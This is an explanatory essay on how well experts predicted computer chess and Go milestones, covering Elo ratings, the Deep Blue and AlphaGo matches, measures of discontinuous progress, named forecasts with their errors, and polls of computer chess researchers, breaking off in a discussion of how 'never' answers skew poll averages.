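# Expert forecasts of computer chess and Go, and what they show about predicting sudden jumps in AI ability

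## Ratings, milestones and what counts as a jump

Computer chess and Go are among the oldest problems in artificial intelligence research. In 1997 Deep Blue, a special-purpose supercomputer from IBM, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the previous decade. Programmers, chess masters, Go professionals and gamblers had long been predicting such results. Chess and Go are an unusually good place to check how well people foresee progress in AI, because many of these predictions survive, the outcomes are known, and players of both games keep numerical records of strength.

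A forecast can be wrong about a date, a result or the speed of overtaking. If someone wrote in 1960 that a computer would be world chess champion by 1970, the error is the predicted year minus the actual year. That is -27 if the 1997 match counts as the event, and the minus sign means that the forecast was too early. A forecast of a result might give a program a 30% chance of winning next week's match. The usual penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), which here is 0.49 if the program wins and 0.09 if it loses. The speed of overtaking is how long a program takes to climb from, say, strong amateur play to a level above every human. A person could name the right year and still expect a decade of close matches when the program needed only months. Speed is harder to check than dates and results, which are easy to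 look up, because it needs a scale of playing strength.

### Elo ratings

Chess players use a scale that Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised for the United States Chess Federation. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. Each player has a number, and the difference D between a player's number and the opponent's predicts how the player will score:

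expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, so an expected score of 0.75 could mean three wins in four games, or two wins and two draws. Players with equal ratings have D = 0 and expect 0.50 each. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91. FIDE uses a lookup table based on a slightly different curve, so FIDE (2023) lists 0.92 for a 400-point lead. An older FIDE handbook text, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the table.

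The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a 200-point gap is designed to mean the same thing between two club players as between two grandmasters. The lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) treat 200 points as one "class unit" and count eleven units from an adult beginner, at about 600, to the world champion. The best chess programs are about four units higher, above 3,600. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan gives the usual ratings for levels between beginner and champion as 2,200 for a master, 2,400 for an International Master and 2,500 for a grandmaster. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2,851, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014.

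After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, times a fixed multiplier. FIDE sets the multiplier at 10 for players who have reached 2,400, so a grandmaster who beats an equally rated opponent gains five points. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score in a single event would have equaled the actual score.

*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) tested the Elo formula on about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2,000 and found that it fits well, with some small biases. Playing white, and so moving first, is worth about 35 points. Humans who face much stronger opponents score a little better than the formula predicts, whereas among chess programs the weaker side scores a little worse. The bias among programs is a reason to be careful with lists that rate programs only against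 each other. A rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, so a program that leads another by 200 points on such a list would not necessarily lead by 200 points if both were rated in games against people.

### Go grades

Go players have traditionally measured strength in grades. Beginners improve from around 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then move up through the amateur dan grades from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. A stronger player can give a weaker one a head start of extra stones on the board, and one stone offsets roughly one amateur grade, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games. Professional grades are much closer together, and the whole professional scale spans perhaps two or three stones.

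European Go ratings put 1 dan at 2,100 and set the grades 100 points apart, but these points are not equivalent to chess rating points. Stronger Go players are more consistent, so a one-grade advantage decides more games at the top than at the bottom. Under a formula that the European Go Database used for many years but has since revised, a 20 kyu player wins about 38% of even games against someone one grade stronger, while a 1 dan wins 27% and a 7 dan wins 19%. Under the chess formula, those percentages make one grade worth about 87 Elo points at 20 kyu, 174 at 1 dan and 249 at 7 dan. A program that gained one grade a year would therefore be progressing steadily in Go grades but accelerating in Elo points.

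### How the programs choose their moves

A chess program combines a scoring rule with a search. The scoring rule turns a position into a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. By Regan's account, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The search generates every legal move, every reply and so on to some depth, scores the final positions, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best option. Programs also follow captures and checks beyond the nominal depth. Depth is measured in plies, and a ply is one move by one side. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so at 35 moves a turn a six-ply search covers about 1.8 billion sequences. A technique called alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already examined, so that each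 extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of about 35. At that rate, doubling a machine's speed adds about two fifths of a ply, so chess programmers cared a great deal about how many positions a machine could evaluate per second. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*.

The same approach failed in Go. A player has about 250 possible moves a turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, according to lecture notes from the University of Alberta. Positions are also hard to evaluate, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) note in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, and a program can't estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces, as chess programs do. Early Go programs relied on rules and patterns that programmers wrote by hand. From 2006, a method called Monte Carlo tree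 search replaced most of that work. The program finishes the game thousands of times with largely random moves, counts how often each candidate move leads to a win, and spends more of these trial games on the moves that are doing well. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which are functions with millions of connections that are adjusted in training. Its policy network trained on nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games on an online server, until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. This narrowed the search to plausible moves. Its value network learned from AlphaGo's games against itself to estimate the winner from a position, so the search could stop early. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), Deep Blue had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned by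 starting from random play, according to *From games to biology and beyond* by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026).

### The matches

The table lists the matches that matter most for scoring forecasts. The last column gives the rating lead at which the Elo formula would have predicted the program's actual score.

| Match | Date | Program's result | Rating lead that fits the score |
|---|---|---|---|
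| Deep Blue v Kasparov | February 1996 | lost 2–4 | −120 |
| Deep Blue v Kasparov | May 1997 | won 3½–2½ | +58 |
| AlphaGo v Fan Hui | October 2015, announced January 2016 | won 5–0 | no finite value |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol | 9–15 March 2016 | won 4–1 | +241 |
| AlphaGo v Ke Jie | May 2017 | won 3–0 | no finite value |

Fan Hui was the European champion and a 2 dan professional, well below the world's best. AlphaGo won all five formal games against him but only three of five faster ones, by the University of Alberta's count. DeepMind kept the match secret for about three months, so people making Go forecasts in late 2015 did not know that a professional had already lost. Lee Sedol was a 9 dan, and he and AlphaGo played without a handicap, with two hours each plus overtime (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Ke Jie was the world number one and played Master, a later and stronger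 version of AlphaGo (Google DeepMind, 2017).

The 1997 chess match and the March 2016 Go match are the default milestones for scoring forecast dates. The Go milestone is debatable, because a forecast about beating the world's top-ranked player should be scored against May 2017, which shifts its error by about a year. That shift hardly matters for forecasts that were off by ten or twenty years, but it matters a good deal for one made in 2015.

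### What a match win proves

Deep Blue's victory is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. Berg found that equal players with ratings of 2,500 and above draw around half their games. In a six-game match between two such players, each has a 39% chance of winning, and there is a 23% chance of a tie. A player who is 100 points weaker, and draws slightly less often, still wins about one match in ten. The 58-point lead in the table therefore has a standard error of roughly 100 points. Six games are too few to tell whether Deep Blue was a little weaker than Kasparov in May 1997 or 200 points stronger. By comparison, according to the older FIDE text, it takes about 75 games for new results to replace a top player's old rating.

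The Go results are more lopsided, and draws are very rare, so each game provides more information. Even so, a player exactly as strong as Lee Sedol would win at least four of five games against him 19% of the time, and a player 100 points weaker would do so 6% of the time. The 5–0 score against Fan Hui is harder to attribute to luck, since an equally strong player would achieve it about 3% of the time, but it only measures strength relative to Fan Hui.

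Calculations about luck also leave out the fact that a match pits one person against one version of one program, and each may have weaknesses that the other has not yet found. Lee won the fourth game after he played a move that commentators called brilliant and AlphaGo made a mistake on its next turn. Over twenty games he might have found more such weaknesses, or AlphaGo might have won all the rest. For these reasons a milestone is best treated as a public event that happened near the time the ratings crossed, either before or after.

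### Measuring a jump

People who call AI progress "sudden" often don't say what they are comparing it with. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, compares it with the earlier trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. To calculate this, a researcher takes the gain since the last data point, subtracts the gain the earlier trend would have produced in the same time, and divides the remainder by the earlier yearly rate.

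Suppose the best program is rated 2,400 and ratings have been rising by 50 points a year. A year later, a new program is rated 2,750, which is 300 points above the 2,450 predicted by the trend. At 50 points a year, those 300 points would have taken six years, so the jump counts as a six-year discontinuity.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it represents at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it represents at least a hundred. It calls one "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, rather than a patchy or noisy one. Catching up with the trend does not count, so if nothing happens for a century and then a century's expected progress arrives at once, the measured discontinuity is zero. The researcher also decides whether the old trend was a straight line or an exponential, and where it began. After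 a single jump, the researcher normally keeps the old trend, but after two in a row usually accepts that a new, faster trend has started.

Jumps on this scale do happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports ten large robust discontinuities and five smaller robust ones across 37 technological trends. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power, and then a nuclear weapon reached some 4,500 times the power of TNT. These counts don't show how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. In chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of even ten years' progress in a long-running Swedish list of program ratings. Whether AlphaGo made such a jump in Go is disputed.

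The measure depends heavily on the old rate. If ratings in the invented case had been rising by 25 points a year, the same 300-point excess would have been a twelve-year discontinuity and would have passed the first threshold. At 50 points a year, a ten-year jump takes 500 points, enough to score about 95% against a program that had stayed on the trend. A hundred-year jump would take 5,000 points, more than the distance from an adult beginner to today's best chess programs, so even a dramatic new program is unlikely to produce one on such a scale.

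A program can also overtake the best humans quickly without a discontinuity. Going from 2,400, the level of an International Master, to Kasparov's peak of 2,851 takes nine years at 50 points a year and three years at 150. If the faster program had been gaining 150 points a year all along, its discontinuity would be zero.

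## Predictions by named experts

Hardly anyone who publicly predicted the future of computer chess or Go used rating points. Most named a year or a number of years, and some gave a reason. For a forecast such as "within ten years", the error given below is the last year of the period minus the year of the event. A forecast that came true a year before its deadline therefore has an error of +1, even though it was right as stated.

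### The first ten-year forecasts in chess

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the speech with his colleague Allen Newell, and a journal published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, almost 30 years after that deadline. The chess forecast was part of a general view about machine intelligence, as Simon also predicted that within ten years computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value.

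Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's reasoning at length. He began with problems that people solve by judgment because no known calculation can solve them. He believed that researchers were close to describing this judgment as rules of thumb, or heuristics, which any large, fast computer could run. As evidence he cited a program that had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another with which he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had proved theorems, a checkers program that played fairly well, and several programs that could play rudimentary chess. He conceded that successful examples were "still very few", but he thought research was moving fast enough to justify the date.

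The chess programs of the time gave this forecast little support. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) dates the first machine that could follow the rules of chess to 1958, and the first program to play like an average tournament player to about eight years later, which left roughly a year to reach world champion. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that the early researchers' wish to imitate human thinking had held every program below a rating of about 1,600 until the late 1970s. Programs improved quickly only after programmers gave up on imitation and searched every move. Simon had therefore expected computers to win by a method that did not work, and more time would not have helped until someone changed it.

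Some chess players were unimpressed from the start. One who had read about Simon and Newell's chess program recalled long afterwards that he or she had laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess", according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. However, people who laughed at forecasts that later came true have had less reason to mention it.

John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, made the next ten-year forecast in August 1968, after losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh. He said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and how the host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's stake. Levy later said the sum was more than half a year's salary.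 McCarthy's forecast required a much weaker program than Simon and Newell's, because Levy was an International Master, far below the level of a world champion.

Until 1977, Levy saw no point in a formal match because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He played the best program, CHESS 4.7, in Toronto in August and September 1978. He drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth, according to *The history of computer chess part 5 Levy's bet*. López-Ortiz (1993), a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, gives the final score in the survey *Computer Chess* as three wins for Levy, one draw and one loss. Under the Elo formula, that score fits a rating lead of about 150 points, although five games are too few to estimate it precisely. Levy had won the bet, but he wrote in The Spectator (1978) that the match had been far harder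 than he had "dreamed possible" ten years before.

Levy won a further five-year bet, then lost 4–0 to the computer Deep Thought in 1989, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. McCarthy was 11 years too early if judged by that match, but perhaps ten if judged by when a program capable of beating Levy first existed, because Deep Thought was already playing at grandmaster strength in late 1988.

Levy reversed his forecast during the 1970s. In about 1973 he wrote that no program would earn the International Master title before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1979 he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually become champion. Both statements appear in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, which excerpts an interview Levy gave to the magazine Omni. He was first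 surprised in 1974, while commentating at a tournament in Stockholm. He told the audience that he would be amazed if a program gave up a piece for a merely positional advantage, and the program then did so.

Levy expected computers to be a hundred thousand to a million times faster within a decade, which convinced him that they would beat the best human players through speed alone. He thought programs would win without acquiring what he called a sixth sense for the right move. As an example of this sense, he cited the former champion Mikhail Tal, who once moved his king towards the center because he felt that it would matter in the endgame, and won by a single move.

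Levy was much too optimistic about the hardware. According to a 1989 newspaper column, the best programs of the late 1970s examined about 4,000 positions a second and Deep Thought about 700,000, a gain of less than 200-fold over that decade. Even Deep Blue, at 200 million, was only 50,000 times faster than the programs of the late 1970s. This mistake didn't make Levy's 1979 forecast less accurate, because he gave no year in it. A few years later he extrapolated from ratings and named a year, 1997.

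### Grandmasters first, then the champion

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he answered, and he offered advice to any grandmaster who was having difficulties. Ten months later Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, in a tournament at Long Beach, California. Kasparov's forecast was at least 12 years too late. The quotation comes from Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought. The English grandmaster Keene (1988) had similar doubts, and admitted in *Henceforward* that he had never truly believed computers would defeat grandmasters. He gave the usual reason, that people have imagination and computers only calculate, but then wondered whether imagination might be no more than inspired guesswork.

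Kasparov partly changed his view. After beating Deep Thought 2–0 in October 1989, he told reporters that machines would beat strong grandmasters in two or three years, according to The Harvard Crimson. He made an exception for himself. *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (Chess for All Ages, 2015) recounts that when he heard about plans for a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, he said he would find a way to deal with computers once they were strong enough to worry him. He wrote to Hsu and colleagues that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the very best players could beat a machine by preparing for its particular weaknesses and using human creativity.

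Kasparov was partly right about preparation. In a 1977 game against CHESS 4.5, Levy played an inferior opening move to take the program out of its stored openings, because he knew it would then exchange knights when it shouldn't. It did, and he got the position he wanted. Twelve years later Levy knew computers at least as well, but he lost every game to Deep Thought. Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the second to a machine about a fifth as fast as the one he had dismissed. A few years after that, the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, was able to study the program Deep Fritz before playing it, and he drew the match. Preparation probably helped the top players hold out for a few more years, but Kasparov had treated it as a permanent defense.

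People close to the machines made the opposite mistake and expected success too soon. In February 1989, Rocks's New Zealand newspaper column *'Deep Thought' in chess* reported a prediction by Hans Berliner that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. If the 1997 match settles the question, he was about five years too early. Berliner was a former world correspondence chess champion who worked on computer chess at Carnegie Mellon University. The column wrongly calls him head of the Deep Thought project; Hsu and colleagues state that faculty members working on computer chess had no connection with their team. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reports that in early 1990 Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer would become champion within four years, which was three years too early by the same measure.

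Rocks doubted Berliner's date. He noted that programmers had always been wildly optimistic, but that the chess writers who said "never" had always been wrong too. He also argued that speed alone should take a machine only so far, because faster search improves a program's tactics, and tactics decide the result less often between stronger players. The theory was reasonable, but he could have checked it against programs' results. Hsu and colleagues describe an almost linear relation between search depth and rating in the 1970s, when each additional ply was worth about 200 points. In *Cracking Go*, Hsu wrote that programs kept improving with depth up to champion level, although better evaluation and more selective search also contributed.

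In a 1990 book, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, according to *'Human' machines*, a 1999 report in The Christian Science Monitor. He based the prediction on how many moves ahead a program had to search to play like a champion and how fast computing power was growing. A computer did so in 1997, a year before his deadline.

López-Ortiz distrusted new deadlines because so many had already passed, and he listed the failures in 1968, 1978 and 1988. He also quoted a colleague's joke that forty years of research had reduced the forecast from "sometime in the next decade" to "in the next three years". He predicted that Deep Thought's successor would beat all but the top ten or fifteen players by the end of 1994, match the top three by 1998, and beat someone of Kasparov's strength during the following decade. He thought people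 would also have improved by then, so a player of that strength would probably no longer be champion. He expected a computer to beat the actual champion by 2022.

López-Ortiz's date of 2022 was correct as a deadline but 25 years too late as an estimate, though he may have been half joking. His predictions for the early stages were quite good, and most of the error came at the end. Improvement among human players doesn't justify it, since Carlsen's record rating is only 31 points above Kasparov's. After the 1997 match, López-Ortiz gave two other explanations. He had thought that grandmasters made only deep, subtle errors, until computers began to find simple ones in their games. He also hadn't considered that the teams would try much harder as they got close to beating the champion.

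### Go

Deep Blue's victory led people to ask when a computer would win at Go. In 1997 Piet Hut, a Princeton astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a New York Times reporter that it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer". When the reporter wrote to him again in 2016, Hut replied that he had been "way off". Both answers appear in the reporter's second article, syndicated in the Deccan Herald as *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*. A hundred years from 1997 is 2097, an error of +81 years against the actual date of 2016.

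Hut pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing Go program after a few months of practice. This was a fair description of the programs, but their low starting level was not evidence of how fast they would improve. According to López-Ortiz, a chess program first beat a human in 1958, and its opponent was a secretary who had learned the rules an hour earlier. Chess programs took another 39 years to beat Kasparov. The Go programs of 1997 were already better than that 1958 chess program, so even if Go programs improved as slowly as chess programs had, the expected date would have been around 2036. A forecast of a hundred years or more required believing that Go was different in kind. The reporter believed this, and wrote in 1997 that a program would need humanlike intuition and pattern recognition to play even a decent game.

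Hsu disagreed and calculated what a champion program would require. He estimated that a Go player has at least 200 possible moves on an average turn. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number a program must effectively examine to about the square root, or 14. Null-move pruning, a newer technique, drops a line of play if one side would still be well ahead after skipping a turn. Together, the two techniques reduce the number to about the fourth root, which is less than 4. Deep Blue used only alpha-beta pruning and effectively examined about 6 moves per turn in chess, so a machine of the same speed could already search 12 plies deep in Go with both techniques.

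Evaluation was the part that needed more computation. To judge who is winning, a program has to know which groups of stones will survive, and checking each group might mean searching a thousand to a million positions. Hsu therefore wanted a machine a million times faster than Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from putting a faster design on one modern chip, another 100 from running 480 such chips together, and a third 100 from ten more years of progress in chip-making. So he wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a world-champion-level machine was possible within ten years.

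AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in the ninth year, but little else in Hsu's plan came true. His lowest estimate of the necessary speed was a trillion positions a second, millions of times more than AlphaGo examined. He also wrote that Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, "won't play a significant role" in beating the best people. Infoproc's *The Mystery of Go* (2014), an excerpt from a WIRED article, quotes the passage. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply to Hsu at the time, called Monte Carlo search obviously the most promising direction. Two years later the Monte Carlo program Fuego, given only the basic rules, outplayed a top professional on a small 9×9 board, as its developers describe in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* Hsu's accurate date is therefore poor evidence that he understood how progress in Go would happen.

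Rémi Coulom invented Monte Carlo tree search and wrote Crazy Stone, one of the world's best Go programs. In 2014, when professionals still gave the top programs a four-stone handicap, WIRED asked him how long it would be until a machine won without one. He answered "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. Winning without a handicap doesn't require beating the world's best player, so AlphaGo reached this milestone when it beat Fan Hui in October 2015, about nine years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

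In May 2014, less than two years before the match in Seoul, a reader commenting on Infoproc's excerpt asked whether anyone had tried Go with deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning from the results of one's own games). This is close to how AlphaGo worked, but the reader said that the approach would not match the best existing programs. Another commenter also guessed ten years, but warned that the date was hard to predict because research budgets for Go were so small.

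For years, Levy also told "anyone who would listen" that computers would reach world champion level at Go in about 2035. He gave two reasons in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written in February 2016, when AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui but not yet played Lee. The first was the number of possible moves, 361 at the start of a Go game against 20 in chess. The second was that strong Go players will say one side has "better shape", but can't explain the idea precisely or put a number on it. Levy reasoned that if experts could not explain their judgment, programmers could not put it into a program, and progress would be slow.

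The first half of Levy's argument was true. But AlphaGo's networks learned from records of strong players' moves, so no player had to explain anything. Levy attributed his mistake to not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis would decide to work on Go. That explanation is generous but incomplete, because Hassabis's team succeeded with a method that Levy's argument had left out.

At least one expert expected a superhuman Go program much sooner. At a conference in January 2015, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked Michael Bowling how long it would take to build one. Bowling, whose group had just essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. AlphaGo beat Lee fourteen months later. Brundage published the answer only after the Fan Hui result, to show that not all experts had been pessimistic, and he recorded no reasoning for it. An upper limit is also easier to get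 right than a single date. Even so, Bowling ruled out the dates that Coulom and Levy thought most likely.

### Which reasons went with which errors

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Error in years | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | computer is world chess champion within 10 years | −30 | early successes and pace of research |
| McCarthy, 1968 | program can beat Levy within 10 years | −11 | none recorded |
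| Levy, about 1973 | no program earns International Master title before 2000 | at least +12, judged by playing strength | none recorded |
| Kasparov, 1988 | no grandmaster loses to a computer before 2000 | at least +12 | human creativity (given later) |
| Berliner, 1989 | machine stronger than Kasparov within 3 years | −5 | none recorded |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | chess champion loses by 1998 | +1 | growth of computing power |
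| López-Ortiz, 1993 | chess champion loses by 2022 | +25 | failed forecasts, human improvement |
| Hut, 1997 | perhaps 100 years for Go | +81 | weakness of existing programs |
| Hsu, 2007 | champion-level Go machine within 10 years | +1 | search and computing power |
| Coulom, 2014 | Go win without handicap in maybe 10 years | +9 | none recorded |
| Levy, before 2016 | Go champion level about 2035 | +19 | size of the game, judgment that experts can't explain |
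| Bowling, 2015 | superhuman Go in at most 5 years | +4, as an upper limit | none recorded |

Experts who based their forecasts on an ability that computers lacked predicted dates that were too late in every case, usually by more than a decade. They were often right about what was missing, but in chess a fast enough search made up for poor judgment. Go programs did need better judgment, and one eventually learned it from examples. To predict a date, these forecasters also had to estimate how long the missing ability would take to build and whether a computer could win without it. In 1979 Levy asked the second question about chess and answered it correctly, but he seems to have asked neither question about Go.

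Arguments based on the game's difficulty have a similar weakness. Hsu and Levy both started from the enormous number of moves in Go but predicted dates 18 years apart. Hsu asked how many of those moves a program could avoid examining, whereas Levy took their number as a sign of how long the work would take.

Simon and Newell argued most clearly from recent progress, and of the forecasts that were too early, theirs had the largest error. Berliner may have reasoned in the same way from Deep Thought's sudden rise, but nobody recorded his reasons. The two forecasts based on growing computing power, Kurzweil's and Hsu's on Go, have the smallest errors in the table. But these are only two cases, and Hsu's forecast came out right even though it assumed a method that nobody used. A similar calculation for chess in 1990 led Hsu and colleagues to suggest a date as early as 1992.

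The forecaster's profession also explains some of the pattern. In chess, people who worked on AI mostly predicted dates that were too early, and players predicted dates that were too late. Coulom is an exception, since he wrote Go programs for a living and his forecast was nine years too late. Another factor is that a forecast can't be too early by more than the time left until the event, but it can be too late by any amount. A forecast made in 1989, for example, could be at most eight years too early about 1997. And many of these statements are famous because they were wrong. Hsu's team opened an article with Kasparov's "No way", and a reporter went back to Hut because AlphaGo had just won.

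Many of the forecasts that were too late also assumed that the amount of effort would stay the same. López-Ortiz admitted this about chess, as did Levy about Go when he named Hassabis. Effort tends to grow once success looks possible. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the world title seemed within reach only after machines had beaten two respected grandmasters, and the recognition that a win would bring attracted IBM. A forecaster who extrapolates from the work of a few graduate students will miss this growth. Coulom's ten-year estimate may have been sensible for the small teams writing Go programs in 2014.

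### What the forecasts implied about speed

Some of these people's statements imply how quickly they expected computers to pass through the range of human ability, though nobody asked them this. Simon and Newell expected programs to go from the rudiments of chess to the world title in ten years. It took about forty, so they were wrong about the speed of progress as well as the date.

López-Ortiz erred in the other direction, and only about the very best players. He predicted that computers would equal the world's three best players by 1998 and beat the champion by 2022, which left up to 24 years for the last small step. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov and then beat him fifteen months later. Two short matches are only a rough guide, but nothing in them suggests that the last step took decades. Kasparov had put an even larger gap between himself and other "strong grandmasters", predicting that they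 would lose in two or three years but giving no date for his own defeat.

Go programs needed a four-stone handicap against professionals in 2014, and Coulom's answer that they would need none in about ten years implies a gain of about 0.4 stones a year. Less than two years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap, so the best program had gained at least two stones a year, about five times the implied rate. This compares different programs from different teams, and Coulom was answering a casual question after a match. But he had watched Go programs improve for almost a decade and still did not expect such a pace.

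## Polls of experts

A poll gives a fairer picture of what a group expected than a collection of individual forecasts, because it includes the unremarkable answers along with the famous mistakes. Some record survives of five polls, four about chess and one about Go, though two of the chess polls may be the same event. All five polled whoever happened to be present and asked only for a date, but some of the answers still imply how fast people expected programs to overtake the champion.

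### Chess in the early 1980s

At a World Computer Chess Championship in about 1980, someone asked the participants whether a computer would ever beat the world champion, and if so when. Ken Thompson, one of the two builders of Belle, the leading chess machine of the time, described the poll in June 2012. By his account, everyone else was extremely optimistic, while he said 2011, which was 14 years too late.

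Thompson was recalling something from thirty years earlier, but a post from the time to an online discussion group supports his account of his own answer. The post, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), reports that Thompson expected a computer world champion in 25 to 30 years, or between 2006 and 2011. Around this time Thompson was measuring how much each extra ply strengthened Belle, and he also thought that searching every move might have hit "a brick wall". Belle and its rival Cray Blitz were then barely at master level. mclure guessed 25 to 40 years, reasoning that a champion program would also need to store tens or hundreds of thousands of chess patterns.

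Two weeks before that post, Belle had won the North American championship in Los Angeles. Several people there also made predictions:

| Who | Prediction | Year implied | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty Newborn, organizer and author of the program Ostrich | 5 years | 1986 | −11 |
| Michael Valvo, International Master and tournament director | 10 years | 1991 | −6 |
| Dan and Kathe Spracklen, authors of the home-computer program Sargon | 15 years | 1996 | −1 |
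| Ken Thompson | more than 20 years | after 2001 | more than +4 |
| Most common answer | about 2000 | 2000 | +3 |
| Some others | never | none | none |

These predictions trace back to an article by Craig Stinson in the January 1982 issue of Softline, a computer magazine. The Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1981* lists that article among the coverage of the championship held in Los Angeles on 8–11 November 1981. Some histories instead place the predictions at the 1982 championship, which would add a year to the first four errors.

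The answers were probably not independent, because the respondents had heard one another's opinions for years. Newborn, Kathe Spracklen and Thompson were all on a panel at Los Angeles about whether computers had reached master level. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), Newborn recalls that almost every annual championship had panels and that the competitors usually went out to dinner after the games. Even so, the respondents' predictions ranged from five years to never.

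Thompson may have been remembering Los Angeles when he spoke in 2012. His two recorded answers from 1981 are compatible, since 25 to 30 years is "more than 20". But Los Angeles was not a world championship, and there had been one in 1980. The Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1980* has a photograph of Thompson in Vienna that year with Newborn, David Levy and other computer chess pioneers. If he meant Los Angeles, he remembered his own answer correctly but misremembered everyone else's, since the most common answer there was three years too late and some people were more pessimistic than he was. Thompson's date was also further from the truth than that of the Spracklens, whom he would have counted among the optimists.

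### Edmonton, 1989

The best-documented poll was held at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada. Forty-three computer scientists and strong chess players gave forecasts of when a program would be good enough to "defeat the human World Champion". Levy and Newborn published the answers in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a chess newsgroup thread, gives the main figures. The mean of the answers that named a year was 2005, and the median, by Whitley's reading of the list, was about 2000.

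Whitley also picked out five individual answers. Hsu, of the Deep Thought team, said 1994. Larry Kaufman, an International Master, said 1995, and Robert Hyatt, the main author of Cray Blitz, said 2000. Levy said 2014, although a few years earlier he had extrapolated a date in the 1990s from ratings. David Cahlander said never.

The median was three years too late, the same error as the most common answer in 1981. It was far more accurate than most of the famous individual forecasts. It also doesn't fit López-Ortiz's joke about a date that keeps receding, because the typical expert still said about 2000 after eight years in which programs had gone from master to grandmaster strength. Some of this agreement may have arisen because 2000 is an obvious round number for anyone who thinks the event is one or two decades away. The respondents had also traveled to a computer chess championship in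 Edmonton. Grandmasters who thought the subject was a waste of time had little reason to be there, so the poll can't show what chess players in general believed.

### What to do with "never"

The published mean leaves out Cahlander and anyone else who said "never", since that answer gives no year to average. The mean therefore makes the group look more optimistic about a computer winning than it was.

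Leaving "never" answers out of an average can badly distort it, as the five answers that Whitley listed show. Four were dates (1994, 1995, 2000 and 2014), with a mean of about 2001, and the fifth was "never". If Levy had also said "never" instead of 2014, the mean of the remaining three dates would have been about 1996. The group's average date would have moved more than four years earlier because one person had become more doubtful about computers.

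Replacing "never" with a very late year makes the mean depend on the year chosen. If Cahlander was the only one of the 43 to say "never", counting the answer as 2100 raises the mean from 2005 to 2007, and counting it as 3000 raises it to 2028.

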